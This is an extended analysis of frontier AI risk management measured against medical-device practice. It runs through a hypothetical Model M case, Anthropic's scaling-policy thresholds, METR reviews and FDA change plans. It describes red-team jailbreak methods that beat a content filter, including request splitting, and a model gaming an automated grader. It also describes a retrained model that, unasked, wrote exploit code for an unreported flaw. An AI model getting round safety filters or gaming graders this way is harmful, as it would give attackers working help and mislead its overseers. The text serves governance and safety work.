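The frameworks therefore contain some version of nearly every step, but the most serious gap is in risk estimation. A capability threshold describes what a model could help someone do, but not how many people would try, how often they would succeed or how much damage they would cause. Two models with the same score could pose very different risks if one were open to everybody and the other only to 50 vetted researchers.

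AI developers' frameworks can also miss hazards. OpenAI's, for instance, covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. A company has to limit the list somehow, but requiring risks to be measurable could exclude the ones it understands least. Under ISO 14971, a hazard stays in the file even if nobody can quantify it.

The frameworks do some things better than the standards. Several start with quick tests and move to thorough ones if the early results look worrying, which saves effort when a company has many risks to check. Some also provide for outsiders to test the safeguards. The device standard, however, is stricter about reusing old results. A manufacturer may rely on the analysis of a similar device only if it has systematically examined how the differences could create danger. Meta and Anthropic also compare new models with earlier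 ones, but Ziosi and colleagues couldn't tell from the frameworks whether the companies examine the differences this way.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to close the estimation gap. A developer would first set a risk tolerance, the level of risk it won't exceed, and then choose pairs of measurements, one for how dangerous the model is and one for how well the safeguards work. If the danger measurement passes a set value, the safeguard measurement has to reach a matching target, and development stops until it does. For Model M, the pair could be the T1 comparison and R1's failure rate. A model that made novices three times as successful would then need a lower failure rate than one that made them twice as successful.

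Campos and colleagues would survey experts to connect these measurements to real harm. They might ask which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points. The answers would still be opinions, and the 2026 paper notes that researchers have barely studied how well such surveys work for frontier AI. But written opinions can be checked against later events, and they make assumptions visible that a threshold alone does not.

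The three papers agree on most of the gaps, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent reviews would be, because several of their authors come from SaferAI and Campos helped write the 2025 memo. The memo also covers only published documents, and a company may do more internally. Developers revise their frameworks often, so they may have since closed some of the gaps.

### Model M's row for cyber misuse

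Model M's team opened a row for cyber misuse in January and fills in the numbers on 5 June, the day after the specialists' report. The developer expects about a million prohibited cyber requests a month. Candidate 4 passed R1, so the team has 95 percent confidence that the model complies with at most 1 percent of requests like those in the test. That allows for:

1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 successful requests a month

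| Field | Entry on 5 June |
|---|---|
| **Hazard** | The model can write working attack code. |
| **Chain of events** | Someone asks for prohibited help, the model complies, and the filter misses it. |
| **Hazardous situation** | A person who intends an attack has help that works. |
| **P1, per request** | At most 1% for requests like those in R1. About 33% with the method reported on 4 June (13 of 40). |
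| **Expected number** | Up to 10,000 a month at the R1 rate. More if the new method spreads. |
| **Possible harm** | Stolen data, lost money, interrupted services. Deaths if a hospital's systems fail. |
| **P2** | Not known. |
| **Severity** | Highest level. |
| **Safer design** | Removing knowledge of software flaws would also cost us R3, the repair of faulty software. Rejected. |
| **Protective measures** | Refusal training, filter, suspension of accounts that keep asking. |
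| **Information** | Warn software maintainers about flaws that the model finds in our own tests. |
| **After release** | Weekly search for the 4 June method. Follow up reports from victims and police. |
| **Owner** | L. Brandt, head of risk. |

The limit of 10,000 applies to successful requests, not attackers or attacks. One person may account for hundreds of the requests. If each try independently had a 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting help at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The limit also depends on attackers behaving as they did in the test. If everyone used the method from 4 June, the same calculation would give about 325,000 successes a month.

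The team separated P1 from P2 at the point where the developer can no longer observe what happens. It could have defined the hazardous situation as occurring later, when somebody runs the code against a hospital. That would make P1 smaller and P2 larger without changing the risk, but P1 would then include steps that the team can't test.

The row can't state how much harm the model will cause, because the answer depends almost entirely on P2:

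| If P2 were | Harmful attacks from 10,000 successes a month |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 a month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 a month |
| 1 in a million | About one every eight years |

The file doesn't show which line is closest. T1 helps a little, but no patients depend on its practice network and no staff are there to notice the break-in. Some attackers would have succeeded without Model M, so the row should count only the harm the model adds.

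More testing before release wouldn't establish P2 either. To show with 95 percent confidence that the model causes less than one harmful attack a year, the developer would have to follow about 360,000 successful requests and find no harm from any of them. That would take three years at 10,000 requests a month, and most of the people involved would be hiding what they did. Setting P2 to 1 doesn't help much, because the model could then comply with no more than one prohibited request in 12 million if harmful attacks are to stay below one a year. Demonstrating that would take about 36 million test requests without a failure.

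An engineer suggests entering 1 in 10,000 for P2, since the form has a box for it and the figure sounds cautious. Brandt asks where the figure comes from, and nobody has a source. She leaves "not known" in the box, attaches the table of three possibilities, and marks the row to be evaluated on severity alone.

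## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The board's risk committee receives the row for cyber misuse with "not known" in its most important box, and has to decide whether the company can release Model M anyway. Device makers face a similar decision before every launch, and ISO 14971 sets the order of the steps.

### How ISO 14971 orders the decision

The company's top management first writes a policy on how to choose criteria for acceptable risk. The policy might require each new device to be at least as safe as similar ones already on sale. Each device's team then uses the policy to set specific criteria in its risk management plan, before it has any results. The plan also needs criteria for harms whose probability nobody can estimate and a method for judging all the remaining risks together.

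The team considers benefits only when a risk still fails the criteria after every practicable control, and when it judges the overall residual risk at the end. A device can fail that final judgment even if each individual risk has passed. Considering benefits late is sensible because a team that could cite them from the start would have little reason to add a guard to a very useful machine.

The risk management file must contain the criteria for acceptable risk, the result for each risk, any weighing of benefits, the overall judgement and the outcome of a final review before sale. ISO 14971 doesn't require the maker to record dissent or set an expiry date for the decision, but the maker must reopen the decision if later information undermines it. An AI developer should probably add both, since its product may change within weeks.

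### Harm to people who never used the product

A patient with a pacemaker bears most of the risk that it will fail and gets most of the benefit. The patient can also discuss the risk with a doctor and refuse the device. If an attacker uses Model M to shut down a hospital, the patients there may never have heard of the developer, and most of the benefits will have gone to programmers elsewhere.

Device makers already count harm to people other than the patient. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury to people in general, along with damage to property or the environment. A defibrillator can shock a bystander who is touching the patient, and stray X-rays can reach hospital staff, so both risks belong in the file. But these bystanders are few and close to the device, and someone has usually trained or warned them. With a frontier model, outsiders may bear most of the harm rather than a small share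 of it, and they have no chance to refuse the risk.

The standard also defines benefit more narrowly than an AI company would like. The definition covers the health of individuals, the management of patients and public health, so saving a programmer an hour would not count. An AI developer has to decide which benefits to count. If it counts everything that customers would pay for, the total will be so large that a small chance of disaster for other people will rarely outweigh it. Model M's committee therefore does not let benefits to customers offset a risk to people who aren't customers. It still counts benefits that those people share, such as safer software.

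### Three tests for AI models

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, the FRONTIER Act bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) each contain a test for acceptable risk. The tests differ most in how they treat benefits.

| | When a risk is acceptable | Role of benefits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
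| ISO 14971 | It meets criteria written in advance | Can justify a risk that fails; count in the overall judgement | The manufacturer |
| EU Code | It meets the company's own criteria, usually capability tiers, with a safety margin | None in the criteria | The company, which explains its decision to the EU's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Safeguards are good enough for the benefits to outweigh catastrophic risk | They are half of the test | The company; a licensed outside body assesses the largest ones |
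| Anthropic's policy | The company concludes that the benefits justify it | Central | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy |

The Code comes closest to the device standard. Its tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The safety margin must allow for testers who failed to bring out the model's full ability and for attackers who get around the safeguards. If a risk fails the criteria, or foreseeably will soon, the company must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The main weakness is that each company writes its own tiers and only has to make the margin "appropriate", so a company could set lax criteria and meet them.

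The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose Model M brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year

If the assessor multiplies probability by magnitude, the benefits outweigh the risk by two to one. The bill doesn't prescribe multiplication, but the definition sets no limit on how bad the catastrophe may be, and a more useful model could pass with weaker safeguards. The calculation also requires a probability, which nobody has for Model M.

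Anthropic's policy uses capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs, then has the company explain in a periodic risk report whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. The company may rely partly on a "marginal risk" argument, which is that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models create anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must also approve the report. The extra approval is a good idea, because every company can make the same argument about all the others.

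### Anthropic's research threshold in 2026

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It would be met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It would also be met if the company were to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

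The policy defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be:

9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, covering models up to 15 July. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

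METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and, from one of its indicators, calculated an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The dispute was therefore mostly about how the company described a close result. "Less than two" was true of the central estimate, but METR suggested "roughly two", which would have been more informative. If Anthropic had applied even a small safety margin of the kind in the EU Code, 1.97 would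 have counted as crossing the threshold.

METR also published its own study of Anthropic on 5 November. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could speed up other developers. That reason is believable, since a method for doubling the pace of research would be very valuable to a competitor, but outsiders still can't check the conclusion. They know that the public version differs from the unredacted one only because Anthropic gave METR access, which few companies would have done.

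Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so its next statements came in filings for investors. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It also removed a line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 9 November, in its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the safety report covers a single model and the filing covers where the company's research is heading.

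### What a dated acceptance record would let an outsider check

The date matters because Anthropic's threshold uses the word "expect". If the company was already forecasting a doubling in August, it had met its own threshold then, regardless of the July indicators. If it wasn't, something changed in the following three months. Neither the filing nor METR's redacted study shows which happened. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the expected acceleration, and that Anthropic didn't let METR describe some material, including forecasts.

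A record signed on 14 August could have settled the question by setting out the threshold as then worded, the central estimate with its range, the forecast for the next models, and who concluded that the company was still below the threshold. In November, an outsider could have compared it with a second record to see whether the forecast had changed or the company had started to interpret its rule differently. The company could black out the figures in the public copy and give the full version to an outside reviewer. The public copy would still show the date, the signatory and the wording of the rule.

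The record should also list the safeguards that the decision relies on. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The list would let someone who discovers such a fault find every earlier decision to accept a risk that assumed the filters were on.

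Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review if a model has crossed the threshold and the company has heavily redacted the risk report. The company itself decides whether a model has crossed, so a cautious "not yet" can postpone this requirement. In this case, METR reviewed the section on research anyway, and little was lost in practice.

### When a company rewrites its thresholds

Anthropic's earlier policies required a set of safeguards for each level of capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy's 24 February 2026 version dropped that approach and separated what the company plans to do by itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit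 to following alone.

Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The company adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument may be right, but it justifies going ahead despite a risk and does not reduce that risk. A good record would keep "this fails our criterion" separate from "we are going ahead because others will". The policy partly does this, since Anthropic commits to acknowledging significant risks from its models even where it thinks its own contribution is limited. It also commits to delaying a highly capable model if Anthropic clearly leads its competitors and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

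The thresholds have also changed. The August report has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic revised its policy four times between 2 April and 8 July, the last time a week before the report's cut-off date.

The timing doesn't show bad faith. Early thresholds are often vague, and Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed one. If a company never improved the wording, nobody could apply its rules. But a company that rewrites a threshold as its models get close to it has already seen some of the results, and writing criteria in advance is supposed to prevent companies from setting them after seeing results.

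Most of the proposed remedies make the change visible. The bill would require a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change to its framework. The Code calls for a changelog with the reasons, a version number and the date. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. A reader can then see that a threshold moved, but not whether the current model would have failed the old one. A developer can show this by judging any model already in development under both versions and recording both results. METR (2026) did something similar when it updated its review of Anthropic's February risk report, publishing the original and updated reviews along with an appendix on the differences.

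### Model M's acceptance statement

Model M's committee approved its criteria on 20 January. For severe harms of unknown probability, no known method of getting prohibited help from the released system may succeed in more than 10 percent of tries, at 95 percent confidence. If a danger threshold falls within the uncertainty of a test result, the company treats the threshold as crossed.

Candidate 4 exceeds one limit and may exceed the other. The specialists' 4 June method worked in 13 of 40 tries, far above the 10 percent limit. In the T1 test, 14 of 30 untrained people broke into the practice network with the model, compared with 9 of 30 with a search engine. That is a ratio of about 1.6, below the threshold of two, but the 95 percent range runs from 0.8 to 3.0. Because that range extends above two, the committee treats T1 as crossed, and the company has to check the identity of anyone who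 connects the model to security tools.

The team doesn't move on to benefits yet, because it can still add a control. It rebuilds the filter to read whole conversations, which makes it harder to hide a prohibited request by splitting it up. It then plans 61 new tries with the 4 June method and allows two successes. If the method really worked 10 percent of the time, the chance of two successes or fewer would be:

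0.9⁶¹ + 61 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶⁰ + 1,830 × 0.1² × 0.9⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049

On 12 June the method works once in 61 tries, and the committee meets six days later.

| Acceptance statement | Model M, candidate 4, 18 June |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Release on 22 June to business customers whose identity we have checked. Release to everyone once the specialists have spent eleven hours attacking the new filter and found no method that breaks the 10% limit. |
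| **Criterion** | As approved on 20 January, unchanged. |
| **Evidence** | R1 passed. 4 June method: 13 of 40 with the old filter, 1 of 61 with the new one. T1: 1.6 times (0.8 to 3.0), treated as crossed. |
| **Not known** | How often prohibited help leads to an attack. Any method that nobody has found yet. |
| **Overall risk** | The rows for cyberattacks, fraud and weapons all rely on one filter. If it goes down, the model stops answering. |
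| **Benefits** | Not needed for the cyber row, which meets the criterion. In the overall judgement we counted repairs to software that the public uses, and left out our revenue and our customers' savings. |
| **Concern from the head of risk** | L. Brandt: on 28 May we rejected a stronger filter as the only remedy, because it does nothing if someone steals the weights. We now depend on one. |
| **Reply** | Correct. Theft has its own row, and this statement doesn't cover it. The release stops if that row fails. |
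| **Dissent** | P. Adler, committee member, voted against: nobody can explain why the limit is 10% and not 1%. |
| **Reply** | We can't either. It is the figure we set before we had results. We will review it for the next model. |
| **Expires** | 31 August, or earlier if we retrain the model, change the filter, or learn of a method that breaks the limit. |
| **Signed** | R. Lindqvist, chair of the risk committee, for the majority (4 to 1), 17:10. L. Brandt, review, 17:25. |

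Adler's objection is the hardest to answer. A device maker can often defend a limit by pointing to similar devices and their injury records, but Model M's committee has no such record. The committee can still show that it chose the limit in January and didn't adjust it in June to fit candidate 4.

The fields for "not known" and "expires" follow the Code, which calls for a company to report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Lindqvist chose 31 August because the retrained model should be ready by then. If the retraining runs late, the committee will have to judge candidate 4 again, considering whatever attackers have found over the summer.

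## Documenting repeated training and later updates

Model M's acceptance statement lapses as soon as the team retrains the model, which it plans to do in August. The developer then has to work out how much of the file still applies. Device makers face that question less often and can answer it more easily.

### How device makers freeze a design

A device maker finishes and tests a design, transfers it to production and then freezes it. Anyone who wants a new battery in the "portable" device has to propose the change, work out what it affects, repeat the relevant tests and get approval before the factory uses the battery. The new battery might change the device's weight, heat and running time. If the case stays the same, the earlier test of whether the device fits the emergency bag still holds.

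Device engineers can finish their drawings before anyone makes a unit, but an AI model's weights aren't final until the training run ends. The resulting file is both the design and the first finished unit. The team can fix the data, code and settings in advance, but these only specify how to make the model, and two runs with the same specifications can produce slightly different models.

The contents page of Model M's file had a question mark beside "transfer" because copying weights is trivial and requires no factory in the usual sense. But customers rarely get exactly what the testers tested. Engineers may compress the weights to make them cheaper to run, then add the filter, system prompt and tools, and load everything onto thousands of machines. Any of these steps can introduce a fault, so the developer replaces the question mark with the head of engineering's name. Before each release,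 her team sends the same 200 requests to the tested copy and the version customers will use, and explains any large difference.

Several versions can also be trained from the same weights. Model M's five candidates all started from one pretrained checkpoint, and the August version could start from candidate 4 or go back to the April weights and repeat the post-training with a better recipe. Going back to the April weights would discard everything candidate 4 learned about refusing requests. "Retrained in August" could describe either option, so the version list has to record which weights each version was trained from.

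A pump's designers decide what it will do, but AI developers discover some of a model's abilities only by testing it. Users may discover others months after release by writing better prompts or connecting new tools. The file can therefore go out of date even if the model's weights do not change.

The biggest difference from devices is that a training change aimed at one behaviour can affect others, because all of a model's behaviour comes from the same weights. Extra training on programming, for example, could also affect how the model answers medical questions or refuses attackers. Raji and colleagues warned of this in 2020, and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked good separately. A team making five changes would need 31 training runs to test every combination (2⁵ − 1). Most teams will test a few changes separately and then the full set, so they will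 learn whether the final model works but often not which change caused a problem.

### What is impossible and what is only expensive

A company short of time may describe expensive work as impossible, so it helps to separate the two.

| What a device maker would do | For a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Finish the design before making the first unit | Impossible for the weights, though the team can fix the recipe |
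| Show that a change leaves other functions alone | Impossible with current methods |
| List everything the product can do | Impossible, though a longer search finds more |
| Test the final version before release | Possible, but takes weeks |
| Repeat every test after every change | Possible, but uses up testers and fresh test requests |
| Record which version came from which | Cheap |
| Keep the old version in case the new one fails | Cheap, since it is a stored file |

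These differences can be overstated. Device designers also revisit earlier steps, as the "portable" example showed, and a released checkpoint's weights don't change when people use it. As long as the filter, prompt and tools also stay the same, a developer can test, approve and release one exact version, much as a device maker would.

That is right about a single release, but the next release raises the question of which old test results still hold. The device maker can give physical reasons why most of them still apply after a battery change. An AI developer has no comparable argument about retrained weights, so it must repeat its tests or accept that it doesn't know whether the old results hold.

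### The FDA's answer for devices that learn

Makers of AI devices faced a milder version of this problem. A maker normally needs new permission from the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily do that, so a company that improved its model twice a year could have spent much of its time waiting for the agency.

In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the law on medical devices. The section lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The agency can require the plan to cover labelling, performance standards for the changed device, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

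Two of the section's conditions would be useful to AI developers. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a weak product approved by promising to fix it later. And a company seeking clearance for a new device because it resembles an existing one must compare the new device with the existing one as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, each device could be slightly worse than the last and still look similar enough.

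The agency finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

1. **The planned changes.** The maker describes each change specifically enough for the FDA to judge it.
2. **The method.** The maker explains how it will develop, test and introduce the changes.
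3. **The assessment of effects.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and says how it will control the risks.

Plans can cover more than new data. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* lists new inputs, a different model architecture and slight changes to the intended use among the acceptable changes.

Most AI devices still lack a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024, or about 17 percent. The FDA's full list held 1,247 AI devices in December 2025, according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). If the 2024 share applied to the whole list, about 200 devices would have plans, but that is only a rough guess, because many of the devices are older than the law and makers can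 add a plan later.

### Fibresolve's second version

The California company Imvaria, for example, added a plan later for its device Fibresolve. Fibresolve analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and reports either "suggestive" or "inconclusive". Doctors use the result alongside other evidence before deciding on invasive tests such as a biopsy.

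The FDA (2025) cleared Fibresolve's plan on 7 November 2025. The plan allows three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as the patient's age, as long as the device keeps its original inputs. Each new version must perform at least about as well as the one before, by the statistical standards of the original authorisation. If Imvaria departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, it needs a new clearance, and selling the device without one would be illegal. Changes within the plan don't require a new application to the FDA, but the company must still review and approve each one and document it in the device's design history.

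The assessment of effects is the weakest part of the public summary. It lists the same risk for all three changes, a loss of clinical performance or of the ability to work on varied patients, and the same remedy, running the test set and checking the software. Adding a patient's lung function as an input creates at least one more specific risk, that someone enters it incorrectly, which the summary omits.

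Imvaria has since built a second version, which adds a second model that uses the patient's age, sex and lung function as well as the scan (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*). If any of these is missing, the device uses version 1. The researchers, who include Imvaria's chief executive, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

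| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients whom it correctly did not flag | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required evidence that neither figure had fallen by as much as ten points, and version 2 passed easily. It made three more correct diagnoses and raised three fewer false alarms than version 1. That difference could be chance, but the plan only required that the new version not be much worse. The ten-point margin is generous, because a drop that large would mean about eight more missed diagnoses among 83 patients, and version 1 caught only 34.

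Comparing each version only with the one before could also let performance decline gradually. On these patients, a version that scored five percentage points lower would probably still pass, and two such drops would lower the detection rate from 41 percent to 31 percent. Fibresolve's plan guards against this by also requiring every version to meet fixed targets. The study tested whether version 2 detected more than 30 percent of cases, and a version that detected 31 percent would be too close to that threshold to pass.

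The choice of patients is a bigger weakness because their scans date from 2005 to 2018. In the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the record of the original authorisation, the agency warned that results on these scans might not hold for modern equipment. It also disagreed with the study's main targets because they favoured the device, and it authorised Fibresolve based on a "small probable benefit". It required Imvaria to run a further study on modern scans after release. Testing version 2 on the old scans shows that it performs about as well as version 1 on those scans, but does not resolve the FDA's doubt about modern equipment. If a change plan reuses the first test, the evaluation of every later version will have the same faults.

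Reusing the patients does make the comparison much more sensitive than using two separate groups would. Because both versions processed the same scans, the researchers could see that the versions disagreed on only ten of the 300. An AI developer can run its old requests to find out what has changed and fresh ones to decide whether the new model passes.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also write, mistakenly, that the FDA authorised the plan with the original device. The agency's letter shows that it authorised the plan later, as an update. The error is small, but a design history file should give the dates of both the plan and the results, because a plan limits a company only if it was written before the results.

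### Updates that the maker releases and updates that happen by themselves

Fibresolve's second version is an example of retraining. ISO's 2026 guide to machine learning in devices distinguishes retraining from continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use. The maker can test a retrained version and reject it, but a continuously learning device may have changed before anyone checks it.

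The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that tries to align their rules, makes a similar distinction between discrete and self-implementing updates. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, dated 7 April 2026, suggests telling users about each discrete update when it arrives. For a device that updates itself, the draft suggests explaining to users how the updates work and what objectives or limits guide them.

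The weights of most frontier models stay fixed between releases, so their developers mainly have to document retraining. If a company let a model's weights change in use, each customer could soon have a different model, and a version list with one entry per release would no longer identify which one. The file would need to include the rule that governs the updates, regularly saved copies of the weights, and a limit beyond which the updates stop.

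The IMDRF draft divides a device's life into eight steps, from planning to retirement, but allows makers to take them in different orders. For example, if monitoring shows a problem after release, the maker might go back to planning and then straight to testing, because new instructions or a fresh evaluation could be enough without retraining. Similarly, an AI developer that rewrites a system prompt needs to repeat the tests even though the weights haven't changed.

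The draft also calls for makers to plan how they would restore an earlier version and to log which version produced each output. AI developers can do both easily, but the logging is often forgotten. A company that replaces its model without recording the switch can't tell whether complaints in the following week concern the old version or the new one.

IMDRF says the draft is neither regulation nor guidance, and acknowledges that generative AI may need more than the draft offers. The FDA is at an even earlier stage. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes no policy and asked for comments by 19 October. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, noted that the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device, so there was no example of a change plan for one.

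According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA's paper raises the idea of retesting a modified device "against the same capabilities", and a change plan is one way to arrange this. Retesting would detect whether the device had become worse at its job, but not whether it had learned to do something new.

The paper also covers devices built on another company's model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such a device may change when the developer updates the model, even if the device maker does nothing. IMDRF advises device makers to check a supplier's version history, update frequency and promised length of support. Model M's developer should expect its customers to ask about all three, and to want access to the old version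 while they test the new one.

### Would a change plan work for a frontier model?

Planning changes in advance would work for routine updates. A team that wants to add programming tasks, correct over-refusal or teach the model to recognise a known attack can describe the change, choose the tests and set the limits before training starts.

New abilities are much harder to plan for. Fibresolve can be wrong about a lung scan, but retraining it within its plan can't enable it to write attack code, because it has only two possible outputs. A frontier model can produce any text, and with tools it can act on that text, so its developer may make only the planned changes and still get an ability that nobody listed. A plan for a frontier model therefore has to limit the results as well as the changes, and send any unexpected result back for a full decision.

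The EU's Code of Practice takes roughly this approach. A company can run lighter evaluations, including automated ones, at the trigger points it has set, and move to a fuller assessment if the results warrant one. The main difference from a device plan is that no regulator approves the limits for each model in advance. The Code is more flexible because it doesn't require the company to predict each change. But automated tests can only detect what someone thought to measure, so the lighter evaluations also need some unscripted testing.

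Companies release models so often that they need a lighter process. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. If each risk evaluation took the Code's 20 business days, four would require 16 weeks of testing in a seven-week period, so a company would have more than two running at once on average. A company with enough staff could do this, but the same few specialists couldn't attack every model.

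A developer that kept up this pace for a year would release about 30 models. Testing each against Model M's requirement R1 would take about 14,000 fresh requests (30 × 473). At the 8 percent failure rate calculated earlier for a good model, the developer could expect two or three good models to fail each year. Each time, someone will suggest running the test again, so the plan should say in advance when a second test is allowed and how many requests it needs.

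Automated grading saves labour but creates another problem when the grader also helps to choose the update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses AI judges that pick which version of a medical system to adopt. A model trained on a judge's scores may learn to raise them without getting better at the task. The paper proposes that makers document a separate clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way. It acknowledges that several of its claims rest mainly on preprints and that nobody has tested whether its proposals are practical. The precaution is still sensible, and for R1 it means that the grader used in training shouldn't also decide whether the model passes.

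### Model M's August retraining

Customers want Model M to be better at repairing software, so J. Okafor's post-training team plans to train candidate 4 further. Under the June acceptance statement, the full risk committee would have to decide again after any retraining. The committee expects several updates a year and doesn't want to meet for each one, so on 14 July it approves a change plan under which L. Brandt, the head of risk, can accept a routine update alone.

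| Part | Model M's change plan, 14 July |
|---|---|
| **Planned changes** | Start from candidate 4. Add programming tasks and more example refusals. Use at most 1% of the computing of the first training run. |
| **Not covered** | New tools, new kinds of input, more computing time per answer, a different filter, or a return to the April weights. |
| **Method** | Repeat R1, R2 and R3. Try each known attack 61 times, with at most two successes. Give two specialists eleven hours to find new attacks and two other testers three days without a script. Use a different grader from the one used in training. |
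| **Expected effects** | Better repairs (R3). Possible loss of refusals (R1). Possibly better at finding flaws to attack. |
| **Full committee decides if** | A test fails, the change isn't covered, or the model shows a dangerous ability that we didn't measure in June. |
| **Compare with** | Candidate 4 as accepted on 18 June, for this and every later update. |

The last row is based on the rule that new devices are compared with the version the FDA originally cleared. If each update were compared only with the one before it, ten slight declines could add up to a large one without being noticed.

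Much of the file carries over to the August version. It comes from the same pretraining run, so the trial runs, the data records and the reasons for the original settings still apply. The requirements, the criteria for acceptable risk and the record of why the team chose candidate 4 also carry over. The cyber row in the risk management file keeps its hazard and chain of events, but its probabilities came from tests of candidate 4, so the team marks them as out of date. The old test results stay in the file for comparison, but none of them counts as evidence about the new weights.

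The training finishes on 14 August, and by 26 August the team has repeated the tests.

| Test | Candidate 4 | August version | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, prohibited requests, filter off | Passed | 1 of 473 | At most 1 |
| R2, legitimate security requests | 96% | 97% | At least 95% |
| R3, repairs to company software | 71% | 79% | At least 70% |
| 4 June attack, new filter | 1 of 61 | 2 of 61 | At most 2 |
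| Splitting a request into four, new filter | 0 of 61 (tested in August) | 0 of 61 | At most 2 |
| New attacks by specialists | 4 June attack | None in eleven hours | None above 10% |

While filling in this table, the team notices that nobody tried the older splitting attack on candidate 4 after the filter was rebuilt in June. The committee had accepted the model without that result. The team runs the missing test and gets no successes in 61 tries, so the June decision stands. They record the August test date in the file and explain why the test was late.

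Every listed test passes. But on the second day of unscripted testing, a tester asks the August version to repair a reported fault in widely used open-source software. The model fixes it, finds a second, unreported flaw, and writes a working attack to demonstrate it. The testers repeat the task 20 times with each version. The August version does this in six attempts, and candidate 4 never does. The developer warns the software's maintainers the same day.

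Neither R3 nor T1 covered a model that finds new flaws without being asked. Okafor's team made only planned changes, but the result is outside the plan, so Brandt can't accept it alone. The June acceptance of candidate 4 also expires in three days, and the committee has to deal with both versions.

| Update record | Model M, August version, 28 August |
|---|---|
| **Parent** | Candidate 4, as released in June. |
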